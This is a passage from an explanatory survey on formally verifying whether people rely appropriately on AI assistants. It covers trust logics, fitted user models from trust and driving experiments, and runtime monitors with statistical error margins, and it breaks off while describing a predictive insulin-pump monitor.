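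PRTL₁* also excludes the repaired calibration formula, which involves the beliefs of both the user and the auditor. It can handle the version of the likelihood formula that involves only the auditor's beliefs, provided the auditor already knows how reliable each label is and has nothing left to learn.

PQRTL₁* is the only fragment with a polynomial-time algorithm. The algorithm runs two copies of the model, requiring both to produce the same observations and keeping the fact false in the second. If the second copy can produce the same observations as the first forever, with matching probabilities, the agent can never be certain that the fact is true.

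A law firm could use this fragment to check a requirement such as "once the assistant has invented a witness, the lawyer will, with probability at least 0.95, eventually be certain that it has". But the fragment allows only beliefs of degree 1, so it excludes "likely" and all the formulas above, which use it. The user in the last example could never be certain that the assistant was strong, however many right answers they had seen.

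That leaves BPRTL*, which has no "always". An author can replace "always" with "during the next 20 questions", which may lose little in a real session. The repaired calibration formula can then be written in BPRTL*. The fragment can also describe a user who relies on the system whenever their belief exceeds a threshold, because it is the only one of the three that lets intentions depend on beliefs.

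The computation can become very large because the algorithm builds an expanded model whose states record everything the agents have observed so far. It uses this record to calculate their beliefs. If each question can produce one of four screens (agreement or disagreement, with a high or low label), there are 4²⁰ possible histories after 20 questions, or about a trillion. For a fixed formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the model, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead that the formula covers.

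Huang and colleagues did not build a model checker for PRTL*, so there are no running times to report. They named BPRTL* as the best starting point for one and considered the other two fragments less practical. They also suggested modelling agents that eventually discard old observations, which makes the problem decidable and may describe people better.

### Taking trust as given

Other researchers simplify the problem by not deriving trust from probabilistic beliefs. *Model Checking Trust-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a thesis on such methods, objects that most formal work treats trust as a belief about another agent's ability and willingness, although nothing guarantees how agents will behave in an open system, where they come and go.

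Drawel, Bentahar and Qu (2020), in *Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time*, attach to each state of an agent a list with an entry for every agent in the system. The modeller uses these lists to specify whom the agent trusts in which situations. As Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, the basic logic, TCTL, uses the lists to determine which states are "trust-accessible", meaning compatible with one agent's trust in another. In TCTL, the user trusts the assistant to give a right answer, given that the user has asked a question, if the user has asked one in the current state and the answer is right in all other trust-accessible states.

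Since trust is now a relation between states, an algorithm can translate the formula into CTL, an ordinary temporal logic without trust or probability, and pass it to an existing model checker called NuSMV. Several extensions keep this general approach:

- Drawel and colleagues added degrees of trust, built a model checker and tested it on a health-care scenario.
- Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues, in *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, added trust shared by a group and trust passed from one agent to another, as when a junior lawyer trusts an assistant because a partner does.
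- Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki (2022), in *Quantitative Group Trust*, combined degrees with groups.
- *Model checking combined trust and commitments in Multi-Agent Systems* added promises between agents, and checking remained possible in polynomial time.

Laarej (2020) automated such translations in *Automatic Transformation-Based Model Checking of Multi-agent Systems* and compared their performance with that of MCMAS, a model checker designed for multi-agent systems.

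These tools could check that a user relies on an assistant only when the user trusts it. But a user who trusts everything would pass, because the modeller declares what the user trusts. Akintunde and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that trust relations are known in advance. The assumption also leaves out the most important part of appropriate reliance, which is whether the trust is warranted.

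### Trust as verified ability

Akintunde and colleagues propose a notion they call actual trust, which is derived from what an agent can do now. Their example is a delivery vehicle with an excellent record, which is a reason to trust it, but too little battery to make the next delivery. An assistant that usually summarises trials well is in a similar position if nobody has given it the transcript.

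By their definition, a user trusts an assistant to achieve a result if two conditions hold in every situation the user cannot tell apart from the real one. The assistant must have an action that brings about the result at the next step, whatever anyone else does, and the result must be among the assistant's publicly declared intentions.

In one example, a sender transmits one bit to a receiver over a faulty channel and waits for an acknowledgement. The model has six global states. The sender trusts the receiver to complete the exchange if the receiver can always get an acknowledgement through. If the channel can block every acknowledgement, the sender does not trust the receiver, even if everyone involved has declared the intention to succeed.

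A formula of this kind translates into a logic of knowledge and strategic ability that the tool MCMAS supports, although Akintunde and colleagues left experiments with MCMAS for later. Checking the underlying strategic logic is decidable, but it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a class that includes many problems with no known fast algorithm.

Actual trust has no probabilities, so it is all or nothing. If the modeller gives the assistant one action, "answer", which may turn out right or wrong, the user never trusts the assistant, even if it is right 99% of the time. If the modeller instead gives it two actions, "say yes" and "say no", then in each case one of them gives the right answer. The user then trusts the assistant if its declared intention is to answer correctly, even if it picks its answers by tossing a coin.

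The definition permits this because it requires only that a suitable action exist, not that the assistant be able to identify it. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge the distinction and leave the stronger requirement outside their paper's scope. Their definition is better suited to tools with guaranteed behaviour, such as a search function that can only return passages copied from a transcript.

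### Trust that changes

Fathabadi, who co-wrote that paper, later argued in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* (2026) that most existing approaches to formal verification wrongly treat trust as a fixed property, whereas real trust grows after successes, falls after failures and sometimes recovers. A proof that a user's trust always stays above some level would show that the user never learns from the assistant's mistakes.

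Fathabadi therefore sketches a trust evolution temporal logic, TETL, to check whether trust changes properly in response to evidence. In plain English, its central formula requires that whenever the user takes in evidence about the system, they eventually adapt their trust by a specified update rule that meets specified criteria. The criteria could require that trust fall in proportion to the severity of an error, be able to recover, and not be manipulated by superficial signals.

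TETL can represent a user who updates badly, which PRTL* cannot. Before seeing any answers, the user who is unsure whether the assistant is strong or weak expects it to be right 77.5% of the time. After one wrong answer, the probability that it is strong falls from 1/2 to 1/9, and the expected accuracy falls to 64%. In PRTL*, the user's belief changes this way automatically. In TETL, the same calculation could serve as the update rule, and a user who still expected 77.5% after the error and never revised that expectation would violate the formula.

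The word "never" is a weakness because "eventually" sets no deadline. A lawyer who keeps filing unchecked briefs for a year after the first invented witness, and only then becomes more careful, still satisfies the formula. For a user's safety, a deadline such as "before the next filing" would matter more than the exact size of the adjustment.

TETL is also much less developed than the other logics. Fathabadi uses the example of self-driving vehicles that revise their trust in traffic signals to show what the logic could express, but does not implement or test it. The paper does not specify how to calculate whether a user has "taken in" evidence or "adapted" their trust. Existing tools such as PRISM would need new operators to check the formula, and someone would have to choose the update rule.

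## Does a proof about a modelled user apply to real users?

A model checker proves statements about a model. If the modelled user switches to 40% of low-confidence answers and a real person switches to 60%, the proof is still valid for the model but does not apply to that person. The value of a proof therefore depends on how well the model predicts what people do, which researchers can test by experiment.

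### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to build a model of a user is to choose its numbers by hand. In the trust game that illustrates PRTL*, Huang and colleagues set the probability that an active Alice invests at 0.9 and Bob's prior that she is active at 2/3. That is enough for an illustration, but if Bob is the type who wants a long-term relationship, he shares only when that prior exceeds 0.4375. A modeller who guessed 0.43 instead of 0.45 would therefore prove that Bob keeps the money rather than sharing it.

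Fitting the numbers to behaviour avoids such guesses, but the results depend on who played and against whom. Hula and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to adolescents and young adults in a repeated trust game. Willingness to trust increased with age and IQ, and males invested more because they were less averse to risk. *In bot we trust?* reports an experiment with 539 people in which players returned less money to a bot than to a human. A model fitted to people playing each other would therefore overestimate how generously they treat software.

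### A user who makes mistakes

A perfectly rational player always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Olejnik, a co-author of the longer PRTL* paper, replaced the assumption of perfect rationality in a 2022 Oxford thesis, *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming*. Olejnik's players are "soft" maximisers, who usually take the better action and do so more reliably when the difference in expected utility is large. In the standard formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(αU), where U is its expected utility and α is the player's rationality. In the accompanying software library, *webppl cognitive agents*, players act randomly when α is 0 and are almost perfectly rational when α is above 100.

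In Kuipers's version of the trust game, sharing is worth $25 to Bob and keeping is worth $20, so a perfectly rational Bob always shares. With α = 0.1, he shares with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62% of the time. With α = 1, he shares more than 99% of the time.

The same formula nearly reproduces the behaviour of the invented user in the 1,000 invented decisions. When the assistant disagrees with high confidence, switching raises the user's chance of being right from 15% to 85%. When it disagrees with low confidence, switching lowers that chance from 67% to 33%. With one point for a right answer and α = 1.5, the modelled user switches to 74% of the high-confidence answers and 38% of the low-confidence ones, compared with estimates of 77% and 40% for the invented user. Both predictions are slightly too low, so a better fit would need another parameter for a general tendency to favour the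 assistant.

With this kind of noise, every available action has a nonzero probability, so no proof can show that the user never makes a given mistake. Even with α = 10, the modelled user switches to 3.4% of the low-confidence answers that contradict their own. A proof can at most put an upper bound on the probability of such a switch.

Olejnik's players gain utility from money and also from mental rewards, such as keeping another player's trust or avoiding guilt. Each player has to estimate the others' mental states. Olejnik implemented the framework in WebPPL, a language for writing programs that describe random processes. The software can simulate players with given characteristics, or infer players' probable characteristics from their recorded behaviour.

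To test the framework, Olejnik had people play the trust game against a bot. The software's predictions of human behaviour were "on par with, and in some circumstances superior to, the state of the art". This result supports noisy utility maximisation as a model of people, but it only compares the software with other methods. Proving a bound of 0.9 requires knowing how far the predicted probabilities are from the real ones. The trust game also has fixed rules and payoffs in money, unlike getting an assistant to summarise a murder trial.

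### Trust that rises and falls

In another kind of model, trust is a hidden state that changes with the system's performance. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) uses one to describe people supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. On each trial, the robot either tried to pick up the object or asked for help. If it tried, the supervisor could let it continue or intervene. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4 and an intervention scored 0, so a supervisor who cared only about points should have intervened whenever the robot's chance of success was below 4/7.

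In this model, trust is either high or low. It may change after each attempt, with probabilities that depend on the task's difficulty, the robot's action and the outcome. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the supervisors' actions. Most supervisors were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, especially on difficult tasks.

The same method can describe someone using an assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user with high trust has a 0.6 probability of keeping it after an error, and a user with low trust has a 0.05 probability of moving to high trust despite the error. If the user is equally likely to have high or low trust before the error, the probability of high trust afterwards is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325. If the user checks 10% of answers when trust is high and 50% when it is low, the chance that they check the next answer rises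 from 30% to 37%.

Models like this are relatively easy to verify. If the assistant's error rate is fixed, the whole system is a Markov chain. But the model has no direct counterpart to PRTL*'s belief operator. The modelled user moves between levels of trust without applying Bayes' rule to the assistant's answers. The probabilities in the example are an observer's estimates of the user's state, not estimates made by the user.

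Mangalindan and colleagues found that trust estimated from behaviour alone corresponded to the trust supervisors reported. When they used the model to decide when the robot should ask for help, the team performed better than with a strategy that ignored trust. A model can be useful for this without being accurate enough for a proof, because the strategy only has to do better on average.

### Predicting individual drivers

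Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, tested predictions about individuals. Sixteen people drove through a simulated city in a self-driving car and were free to switch the automation on or off. At intersections, they rated their trust in the automation, the risk of an accident and their mental workload.

The model has 12 parameters for each driver. Trust at the next second is *aT* + *bd* + *c*, where *T* is trust now and *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Similar equations describe perceived risk and workload. Each driver has a threshold for each of the three, and the model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold.

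When the model was fitted to each driver's whole trip, its output matched whether the automation was on or off with more than 80% accuracy for 13 of the 16 drivers. This accuracy can be misleading when a driver seldom switches the automation on or off. For participant 02, who seldom did, the model was right 90% of the time without ever predicting a change.

A stricter test is to fit the model to the first half of a trip and use it to predict the second. Jeevanandam and Jain did this for the seven drivers the model had described best. Accuracy averaged about 71% and ranged from 36% to 100%. For two drivers, it was below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

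Some models have much smaller reported errors. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) describes a driving simulator experiment with 49 people. It defines over-trust as a driver not intervening when the AI is performing worse than a human would. Its model predicted over-trust at the next time step with 97.8% accuracy. But a proof usually covers many steps. If errors were independent, the chance of 20 correct predictions in a row would be 0.978²⁰, or about 64%.

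The drivers also differed in what made them rely on the car. In the fitted models, trust crossed its threshold for nine drivers, perceived risk alone did for three, and no factor did for the remaining four. A specification that mentioned only trust would not cover the three drivers who responded to risk alone.

The automation in Jeevanandam and Jain's experiment never made an error, although the drivers did not know this. A model fitted to data like this can predict when someone will switch off a reliable system, but the data contain no evidence about what they will do when the system is wrong.

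### When the aid is wrong

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied that situation with 208 crowd workers. Each saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could open two evidence documents before choosing whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research".

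Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The evidence was one click away, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. Asking for more research also added no work for them, since they did not have to do it. At work, where research takes time, people may use more of the wrong verdicts.

Experience helped readers in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but even the very experienced ones were right less than half the time when the supposed AI was wrong. Warren and colleagues found that prior familiarity with the claims made no difference.

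Experts can also rely on AI too little. Research by Logg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that experts discounted an algorithm's advice more than laypeople did. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), an observational study of 22 people checking data-driven articles, three participants who worked with AI or data deliberately minimised their use of the AI checker. This protects them from its errors, but they also lose the benefit when it is right.

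Of the 22 participants, 13 let the AI make an initial assessment and then made the final decision themselves, while six worked by hand first and used the AI as a supplement. Two did both at different times. Another participant stopped using the AI checker for the rest of the session after one wrong verdict. A hidden-state model could describe this person with a level of trust that never recovers, but an average recovery rate fitted to the whole group would hide this lack of recovery.

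Averages are even more misleading when people fall into opposite groups. When people answered six questions with a chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), the most common patterns were to look at sources outside the AI for all six (82 people) or for none (63 people).

Suppose a modeller represented everyone by a single user who checks each answer with probability 0.5. A model checker would prove that this user checks at least one of the six answers with probability 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98%. In a population where half the people always check and half never do, the average rate is the same, but only 50% check at least once, so the 98% proved for the average user would be far too high for this population.

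### Misjudging oneself

Whether people follow advice also depends on how good they think they are at the task. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI. Those who thought they had done better than they really had relied on the AI significantly less, which hurt their results. The researchers connect this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who perform poorly at a task to overrate their skill.

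He and colleagues also tried a tutorial that showed people their mistakes and explained the right answers. It made self-assessments more accurate, but the gains in appropriate reliance were limited. Participants who had underestimated themselves relied less appropriately after the tutorial than similar people who had not taken it. The researchers suggest that learning how well they had done may have made these participants feel superior to the AI.

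Such a user can satisfy a specification that mentions only high confidence in the assistant. Suppose that someone correctly believes the invented assistant is right 80% of the time, but thinks they are right 85% of the time themselves, when the true figure is 70%. If they treat the two error rates as independent, then whenever the assistant disagrees they put the chance that it is right at

(0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12/0.29 = 0.41

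The real figure is 0.66. Because of their mistaken estimate, the user keeps their own answer every time and never benefits from the assistant. The calibration formula in the previous section still holds for this user, because it restricts only beliefs of at least 0.9. To detect the error, a specification needs a clause about what users believe about themselves or one about the answers they reject.

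### From trust to action

Warren and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the AI, using a questionnaire after the task. Trust correlated with how often participants had used the AI's verdicts at *r* = 0.425, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance between people. If both follow a bell curve, about 64% of people with above-average trust would also rely on the AI more than average, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reprints the experiment as a thesis chapter, so the same figure there is not a replication.

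The correlation itself is uncertain. Warren and colleagues divided participants into three groups, who saw different explanations, and report a negative correlation in each (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). A positive overall correlation is consistent with these only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and reliance, but the study found no significant difference in either. At least one set of figures is probably wrong or has a reversed sign. Participants' comments fit the positive correlation better, since some said they had checked the evidence because they did not trust the AI. The group figures would imply a weak relationship, in which trust accounts for 3% to 12% of the variation in reliance.

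Beliefs may matter more than these results suggest. The questionnaire measured a general attitude to the system, whereas a belief operator in PRTL* can refer to one particular answer. Someone may trust an assistant in general and still doubt what it has just said. Each person also made only eight decisions, so part of the unexplained variation is chance. A closer test would have people estimate how likely each answer is to be right before they decide whether to use it.

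Even so, a proof about what a user believes does not establish what the user will do. Huang and Kwiatkowska allow for this difference by defining trust as an evaluation that "may lead to a decision" to rely on the other agent. A proof about behaviour depends on the further assumption that people adopt any answer they believe strongly enough.

Suppose someone proves that a user will believe at most 5% of the assistant's wrong answers. If the user adopts every answer they believe and no others, overreliance is at most 5%. But if the user is often in a hurry and also adopts 20% of the answers they do not believe, the limit rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 24%. The proof about belief is the same in both cases, but 19 of those 24 percentage points depend on the 20% adoption rate, which only an experiment can supply.

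### Proving it for a range of users

A modeller who doubts that a user's behaviour fits one set of numbers can prove a property for a whole range of them. The lawyer in the first section's example skips the check on each AI draft with probability 0.1. If that probability is *s* instead, and nothing else changes, the brief that reaches the court is a checked one with probability

0.7(1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.3(1 − *s*))

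This falls as *s* rises, so the worst lawyer in any range is the one who skips most often.

| Probability of skipping the check | Guaranteed probability that the filed brief is a checked one |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0 to 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 |

The guarantee holds even if the lawyer's habits change from one draft to the next, provided they stay within the range. But it weakens as the range widens. If it has to cover people like the 63 participants who never looked at an outside source, it guarantees nothing.

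A modeller could leave out such people and make a claim about most users instead, but the sample size limits how large a majority the claim can cover. If the modeller fixes a range in advance and 20 randomly chosen users all fall within it, the modeller can be 95% confident that at least 86% of all users do. To be as confident about 99% of users, the modeller would need about 300 randomly chosen users, all within the range. The driving studies had 16 and 20 participants.

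In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) calculate a range of possible values for a driver's trust, perceived risk and workload, instead of a single estimate. Their method assumes that unmeasured influences are limited in size, and uses the smallest limits that fit the first part of the driver's trip. It predicted when drivers would use the automation, from 15 to 60 seconds ahead, better than a standard probabilistic method did.

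On the rest of the trip, the sets agreed with at least 75% of the reports from each of 11 drivers, out of the 14 with published results. Each driver gave only a few reports, so 75% can mean three out of four. Averaged over a driver's trip, the sets covered between 0.4% and 38% of all possible values. The sets agreed with every report from four drivers, but two of those drivers had the widest sets, at 34% and 38%, and wider sets are easier to agree with.

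In theory, each set is certain to contain the driver's true state if the first part of the trip included every kind of behaviour characteristic of that driver. Jeevanandam and Jain call this assumption unrealistic. When a driver acts outside the fitted limits, the set of possible states becomes empty, and the program refits the model at the driver's next report. One driver's reports fell outside the predicted range twice, and the second refit widened the limits, which made the estimates less precise for the rest of the trip.

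## Can a monitor check reliance while an assistant is in use?

The models in the previous section often failed to predict individual people. A runtime monitor doesn't need to predict anyone, because it checks the log of a real user's actions against a formula. But it can check only what the log contains, and most definitions of appropriate reliance refer to things that ordinary logs leave out.

### From a formula to a monitor

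An algorithm can write the monitor. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, start from a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has "always", "eventually" and "until" but no probabilities or beliefs. After each event, the finished monitor reports one of three verdicts:

- *Violated*, if the formula will be false however the run continues.
- *Satisfied*, if the formula will be true however the run continues.
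- *Undecided*, if the answer still depends on what happens next.

For the rule "the lawyer does not file the brief until they have opened the trial transcript", the algorithm builds two automata, one that accepts every endless run that obeys the rule and one that accepts every endless run that breaks it. In each automaton, it marks the states from which no continuation can be accepted. If every state the first automaton could be in after reading the log is marked, the verdict is "violated". If the same is true of the second, the verdict is "satisfied". The algorithm then merges the two automata and removes redundant states.

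The monitor for the lawyer's rule is left with three states, one for each verdict. It reports "satisfied" as soon as the lawyer opens the transcript, before the filing. No later event can change a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated".

No smaller deterministic machine can do the same job, and the monitor gives its verdict at the earliest event that settles the question. Bauer and colleagues tried the method on a collection of formulas from real projects, and almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions. The software *LTL3 Tools* generates such monitors. Running a monitor takes little computation because it follows only the run that happens, whereas a model checker has to consider every run that could happen. In the earlier example of 20 questions with four possible screens each, the monitor follows one history instead of a trillion.

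Some monitoring languages add deadlines and counters. In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command. A law firm could similarly require its lawyers to open the transcript within a day of receiving a summary, and count how often they don't.

Engineers usually design such monitors to check the AI, not its user. Rule-based monitors for language-model agents check what the agent does, for example that it never deletes a file without permission. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding AI components with simpler guards, because testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in them. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on a pedestrian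 detector in a simulated car. It caught 29 of the 31 runs in which the detector broke a safety rule without any warning. In the other two, the detector confidently mistook a pedestrian for something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover. A monitor like this could stop an assistant from citing a case that doesn't exist, but it would not detect how many of the citations the lawyer checked.

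### What one log can refute

A single event can violate some requirements. The violation must show up in finite time, and nothing later can undo it (Clarkson and Schneider, 2008, *Hyperproperties*). Filing a brief before opening the transcript meets both conditions. So does relying on a wrong answer, if the requirement is the earlier outcome formula ("always, if the user relies, the answer is right") and the monitor learns that the answer was wrong.

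| Requirement | Can one log refute it? | Can one log confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer never files any brief before opening that trial's transcript | Yes | No, because there may be another brief |
| The lawyer eventually opens the transcript | No | Yes |
| After every error, the lawyer eventually becomes more careful | No | No |
| After every error, the lawyer checks the next answer | Yes | No |
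| Every answer the lawyer relies on has at least a 90% chance of being right | No | No |

The third row, like Fathabadi's formula for trust that adapts to evidence, has no deadline, so a monitor for it would report "undecided" forever. The fourth row has a deadline, so a monitor can detect a violation.

The last row is the likelihood formula. An answer with a 90% chance of being right is wrong one time in ten, so a single wrong answer doesn't prove that the requirement was violated. If the lawyer relied on five such answers, all five would be wrong once in 100,000 times. Five wrong answers would therefore be strong evidence of a violation, but they would not prove it.

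Clarkson and Schneider make a similar distinction about response times. "The average response time in each run is under a second" is a claim about individual runs, but "the average over all runs is under a second" is not, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others. Claims about beliefs also depend on more than one run. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, lists knowledge among the concepts that require comparing several runs. In PRTL*, whether a belief claim holds depends on every history that would have looked the same to the user, but the log records only the one that happened.

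A requirement about a rate becomes refutable if it specifies the number of cases. Suppose a user must keep at least 70 of their first 100 right answers that the assistant contradicts. A monitor can report a violation as soon as the user gives up a 31st such answer. The user in the 1,000 invented decisions, who gives up half of such answers, would typically reach that point after about 62 of these cases, or about 560 decisions overall. But the result covers only those cases, not the user's general tendency. Someone who keeps 70% of such answers in the long run would fail this test about 45% of the time by chance.

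### The four facts a monitor needs

To calculate RAIR or RSR, a monitor needs the user's initial judgement, the assistant's answer, the user's final decision and the correct answer. Without all four, it can calculate only cruder measures.

| What the log contains | What the monitor can calculate | Invented user |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's answer and final act | Agreement fraction | 0.88 |
| Assistant's answer, final act and first judgement | Switch fraction | 0.63 |
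| Assistant's answer, final act and truth | Share of the assistant's wrong answers that the user ends up giving | 0.725 |
| All four | RAIR and RSR | 0.70 and 0.50 |

In ordinary use, people ask an assistant because they haven't worked out an answer, so there is often no first judgement to record. An employer could make staff record their own answer first, but this would take time and, like cognitive forcing in experiments, could change the behaviour being measured. The person's final act may also go unrecorded. For example, the company that runs the assistant can log the summary it gave a lawyer but may never see the lawyer's brief.

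People often learn late, or never, whether an assistant's answer was correct. A judge may discover a false statement in a brief only months later, when comparing it with the transcript. Asking users whether their trust is warranted is a poor substitute, because a user who confidently believes a wrong answer will say yes. The study in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asked people whether their trust matched the systems' performance because it had no measurements of that performance.

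The correct answer is also more likely to become known in some cases than in others. Suppose it becomes known in 60% of the cases where the invented user wrongly gave it up, because mistakes have consequences, but in only 20% of the cases where the user rightly kept it. The monitor would then count 33 of the 55 bad switches and 11 of the 55 good refusals. It would report an RSR of 11/44, or 0.25, when the real figure is 0.50. More data of this kind would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. To avoid this, someone has to choose decisions at random and establish the correct answer to each, whatever the user did.

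### How many decisions it takes

Suppose an auditor has established the right answer to all 1,000 invented decisions. The RSR still rests on only the 110 in which the user was first right and the assistant wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin of error for a rate estimated from *n* independent cases:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the true rate lies outside the margin. With δ = 0.05 and *n* = 110, the margin is 0.13, so the RSR is between 0.37 and 0.63 with 95% confidence. From this range, the monitor can report that a requirement of at least 0.35 is satisfied, one of at least 0.65 is violated, and one of at least 0.50 is undecided.

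A margin of 0.05 requires 738 relevant cases. Since these make up 11% of decisions, the auditor would need about 6,700 decisions. A user who asks 20 questions per working day would take well over a year to make that many decisions.

As an assistant improves, it becomes much harder to tell whether the user can catch its errors, because it makes fewer of them. If it improves until only 1% of decisions are relevant cases, reaching the same margin takes about 74,000 decisions, or some 15 years of that user's work.

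To measure RSR, the auditor needs to check only disagreements, which the monitor can detect without the correct answer. In the invented data, 32% of decisions are disagreements, so the auditor would have to establish the truth for about 2,150 decisions instead of 6,700. At ten minutes each, that would still take about 360 hours of expert work.

Hoeffding's inequality also gives a wide margin, because it holds for any true rate and any number of cases. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of 0.09 for the 110 cases and needs only about 385 cases, or 3,500 decisions, for a margin of 0.05. Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. If a tired user accepts several wrong answers in one afternoon, those cases provide less information than the same number spread over a month.

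Combining the records of 100 such users would produce 6,700 decisions in less than a week. But the result would be a group average, and it could look acceptable even if some users accepted every error.

### A monitor that never stops looking

These margins assume that someone checks the data once, at a time chosen in advance. A monitor checks the data after every decision, and each check is another chance to be wrong. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish two guarantees. A "pointwise sound" monitor has a small chance of error at each moment, but it will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs forever. A "uniformly sound" monitor has a small chance of ever being wrong. An employer who plans to withdraw the assistant as soon as the monitor reports a violation needs the uniform guarantee, because a single false alarm would trigger the withdrawal.

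For a rate that stays constant, Cano and colleagues give this uniform margin:

margin = √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln *n* / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / *n*)

With 110 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.27, about twice that for a single look. The monitor could then report only that the invented user's RSR is between 0.23 and 0.77. A compromise is to plan ten looks in advance and allow each a 0.5% chance of error, which gives a margin of 0.17.

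The table shows how much data each approach needs for a margin of 0.05.

| When the monitor reports | Relevant cases | Decisions, if 11% are relevant | Decisions, if 1% are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 738 | 6,700 | 74,000 |
| Ten planned times | 1,200 | 10,900 | 120,000 |
| After every case | 3,700 | 33,600 | 370,000 |

All these figures assume that the user's behaviour stays the same while the monitor runs. But users learn, get tired and change jobs, and developers update their models. If the developer releases a new model every three months, a user who asks 20 questions per working day makes only about 1,250 decisions with each version. That gives a margin of about 0.12 if the data are checked only once, and the count has to restart with the next version.

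Cano and colleagues illustrate the danger with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone tosses one coin for a long while before switching to the other. Half the tosses are heads in the long run, but a monitor designed for a single unchanging coin will confidently report a bias.

An average can also hide a change for the worse. Suppose the invented user kept 44 of the first 55 right answers that the assistant contradicted, but only 11 of the last 55. The overall RSR is still 0.50, but the user's recent rate is 0.20. A monitor that used only the latest 55 cases and checked once would have a margin of 0.18, which is wide but enough to show that something had changed. With a shorter window, the monitor detects changes sooner but measures them less precisely.

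A monitor can always measure exactly what share of right answers a user has kept so far, but it cannot predict what the user will do in the long run without some assumption about how the user's behavior changes. A user might keep every right answer for a thousand cases and then never keep another, with no sign of the change in the first thousand.

Weaker assumptions require more data. One method that Cano and colleagues survey allows behaviour to move between hidden states, such as careful and hurried, if the monitor has an upper limit on the "mixing time", roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops affecting behaviour. For a simple frequency, the method's error formula implies that a mixing time of τ steps requires 9τ times as many observations as a constant rate does. If a user's mood takes ten decisions to wear off, the monitor needs 90 times as many observations.

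### A template from fairness

Computer scientists have already built monitors for statistics very similar to RAIR and RSR, to check whether software treats groups of people fairly. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, use the example of a bank that lends to two groups. One fairness measure, equal opportunity, takes the applicants who would repay and compares the share who get a loan in each group:

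P(loan | group A, would repay) − P(loan | group B, would repay)

Each term is a conditional probability, like RAIR and RSR. PRTL* has no operator for "given that", but these monitors use counters to estimate conditional probabilities. For RSR, one counter would go up whenever the user's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong, and a second would go up if the user then kept their answer. The monitor would divide the second count by the first and report the result with a margin of error. In the lending and college admission examples that Henzinger and colleagues tested, each update took less than a millisecond.

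The difference between two groups has a counterpart too. Instead of two groups of applicants, a reliance monitor would compare right and wrong advice:

P(switch | user wrong, assistant right) − P(switch | user right, assistant wrong)

The invented user's score is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A user who could not tell good advice from bad would score 0. Even after 1,000 decisions with known answers, applying Hoeffding's inequality to both rates gives a margin of 0.24, so a monitor using this cautious bound could not rule out that the user was switching blindly. The normal approximation gives a margin of 0.11, which would rule it out.

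Nobody appears to have published a fairness monitor adapted to RAIR or RSR. The mathematics would carry over, but so would the difficulty of finding out which decisions were right. Cano and colleagues note that the standard lending example assumes the bank learns whether every applicant would have repaid, including those it rejects. A real bank doesn't learn this about rejected applicants, and a user may likewise never learn whether an answer they ignored was right.

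### Predicting a violation before it happens

The monitors so far report a violation only after it has happened. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents one that predicts violations in time to prevent them. Its main example is an automatic insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, where the uncertainty comes from the patient's body and eating habits.

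A neural network predicts the patient's blood glucose for the next 30 minutes from the previous 30 minutes of data. The program runs the network 30 times, randomly leaving out some of its connections each time, and uses the spread of the results to calculate a 95% range for each moment. Glucose is required to always stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Dong and colleagues write this requirement in signal temporal logic with uncertainty (STL-U), which handles numerical quantities whose predicted values are ranges.

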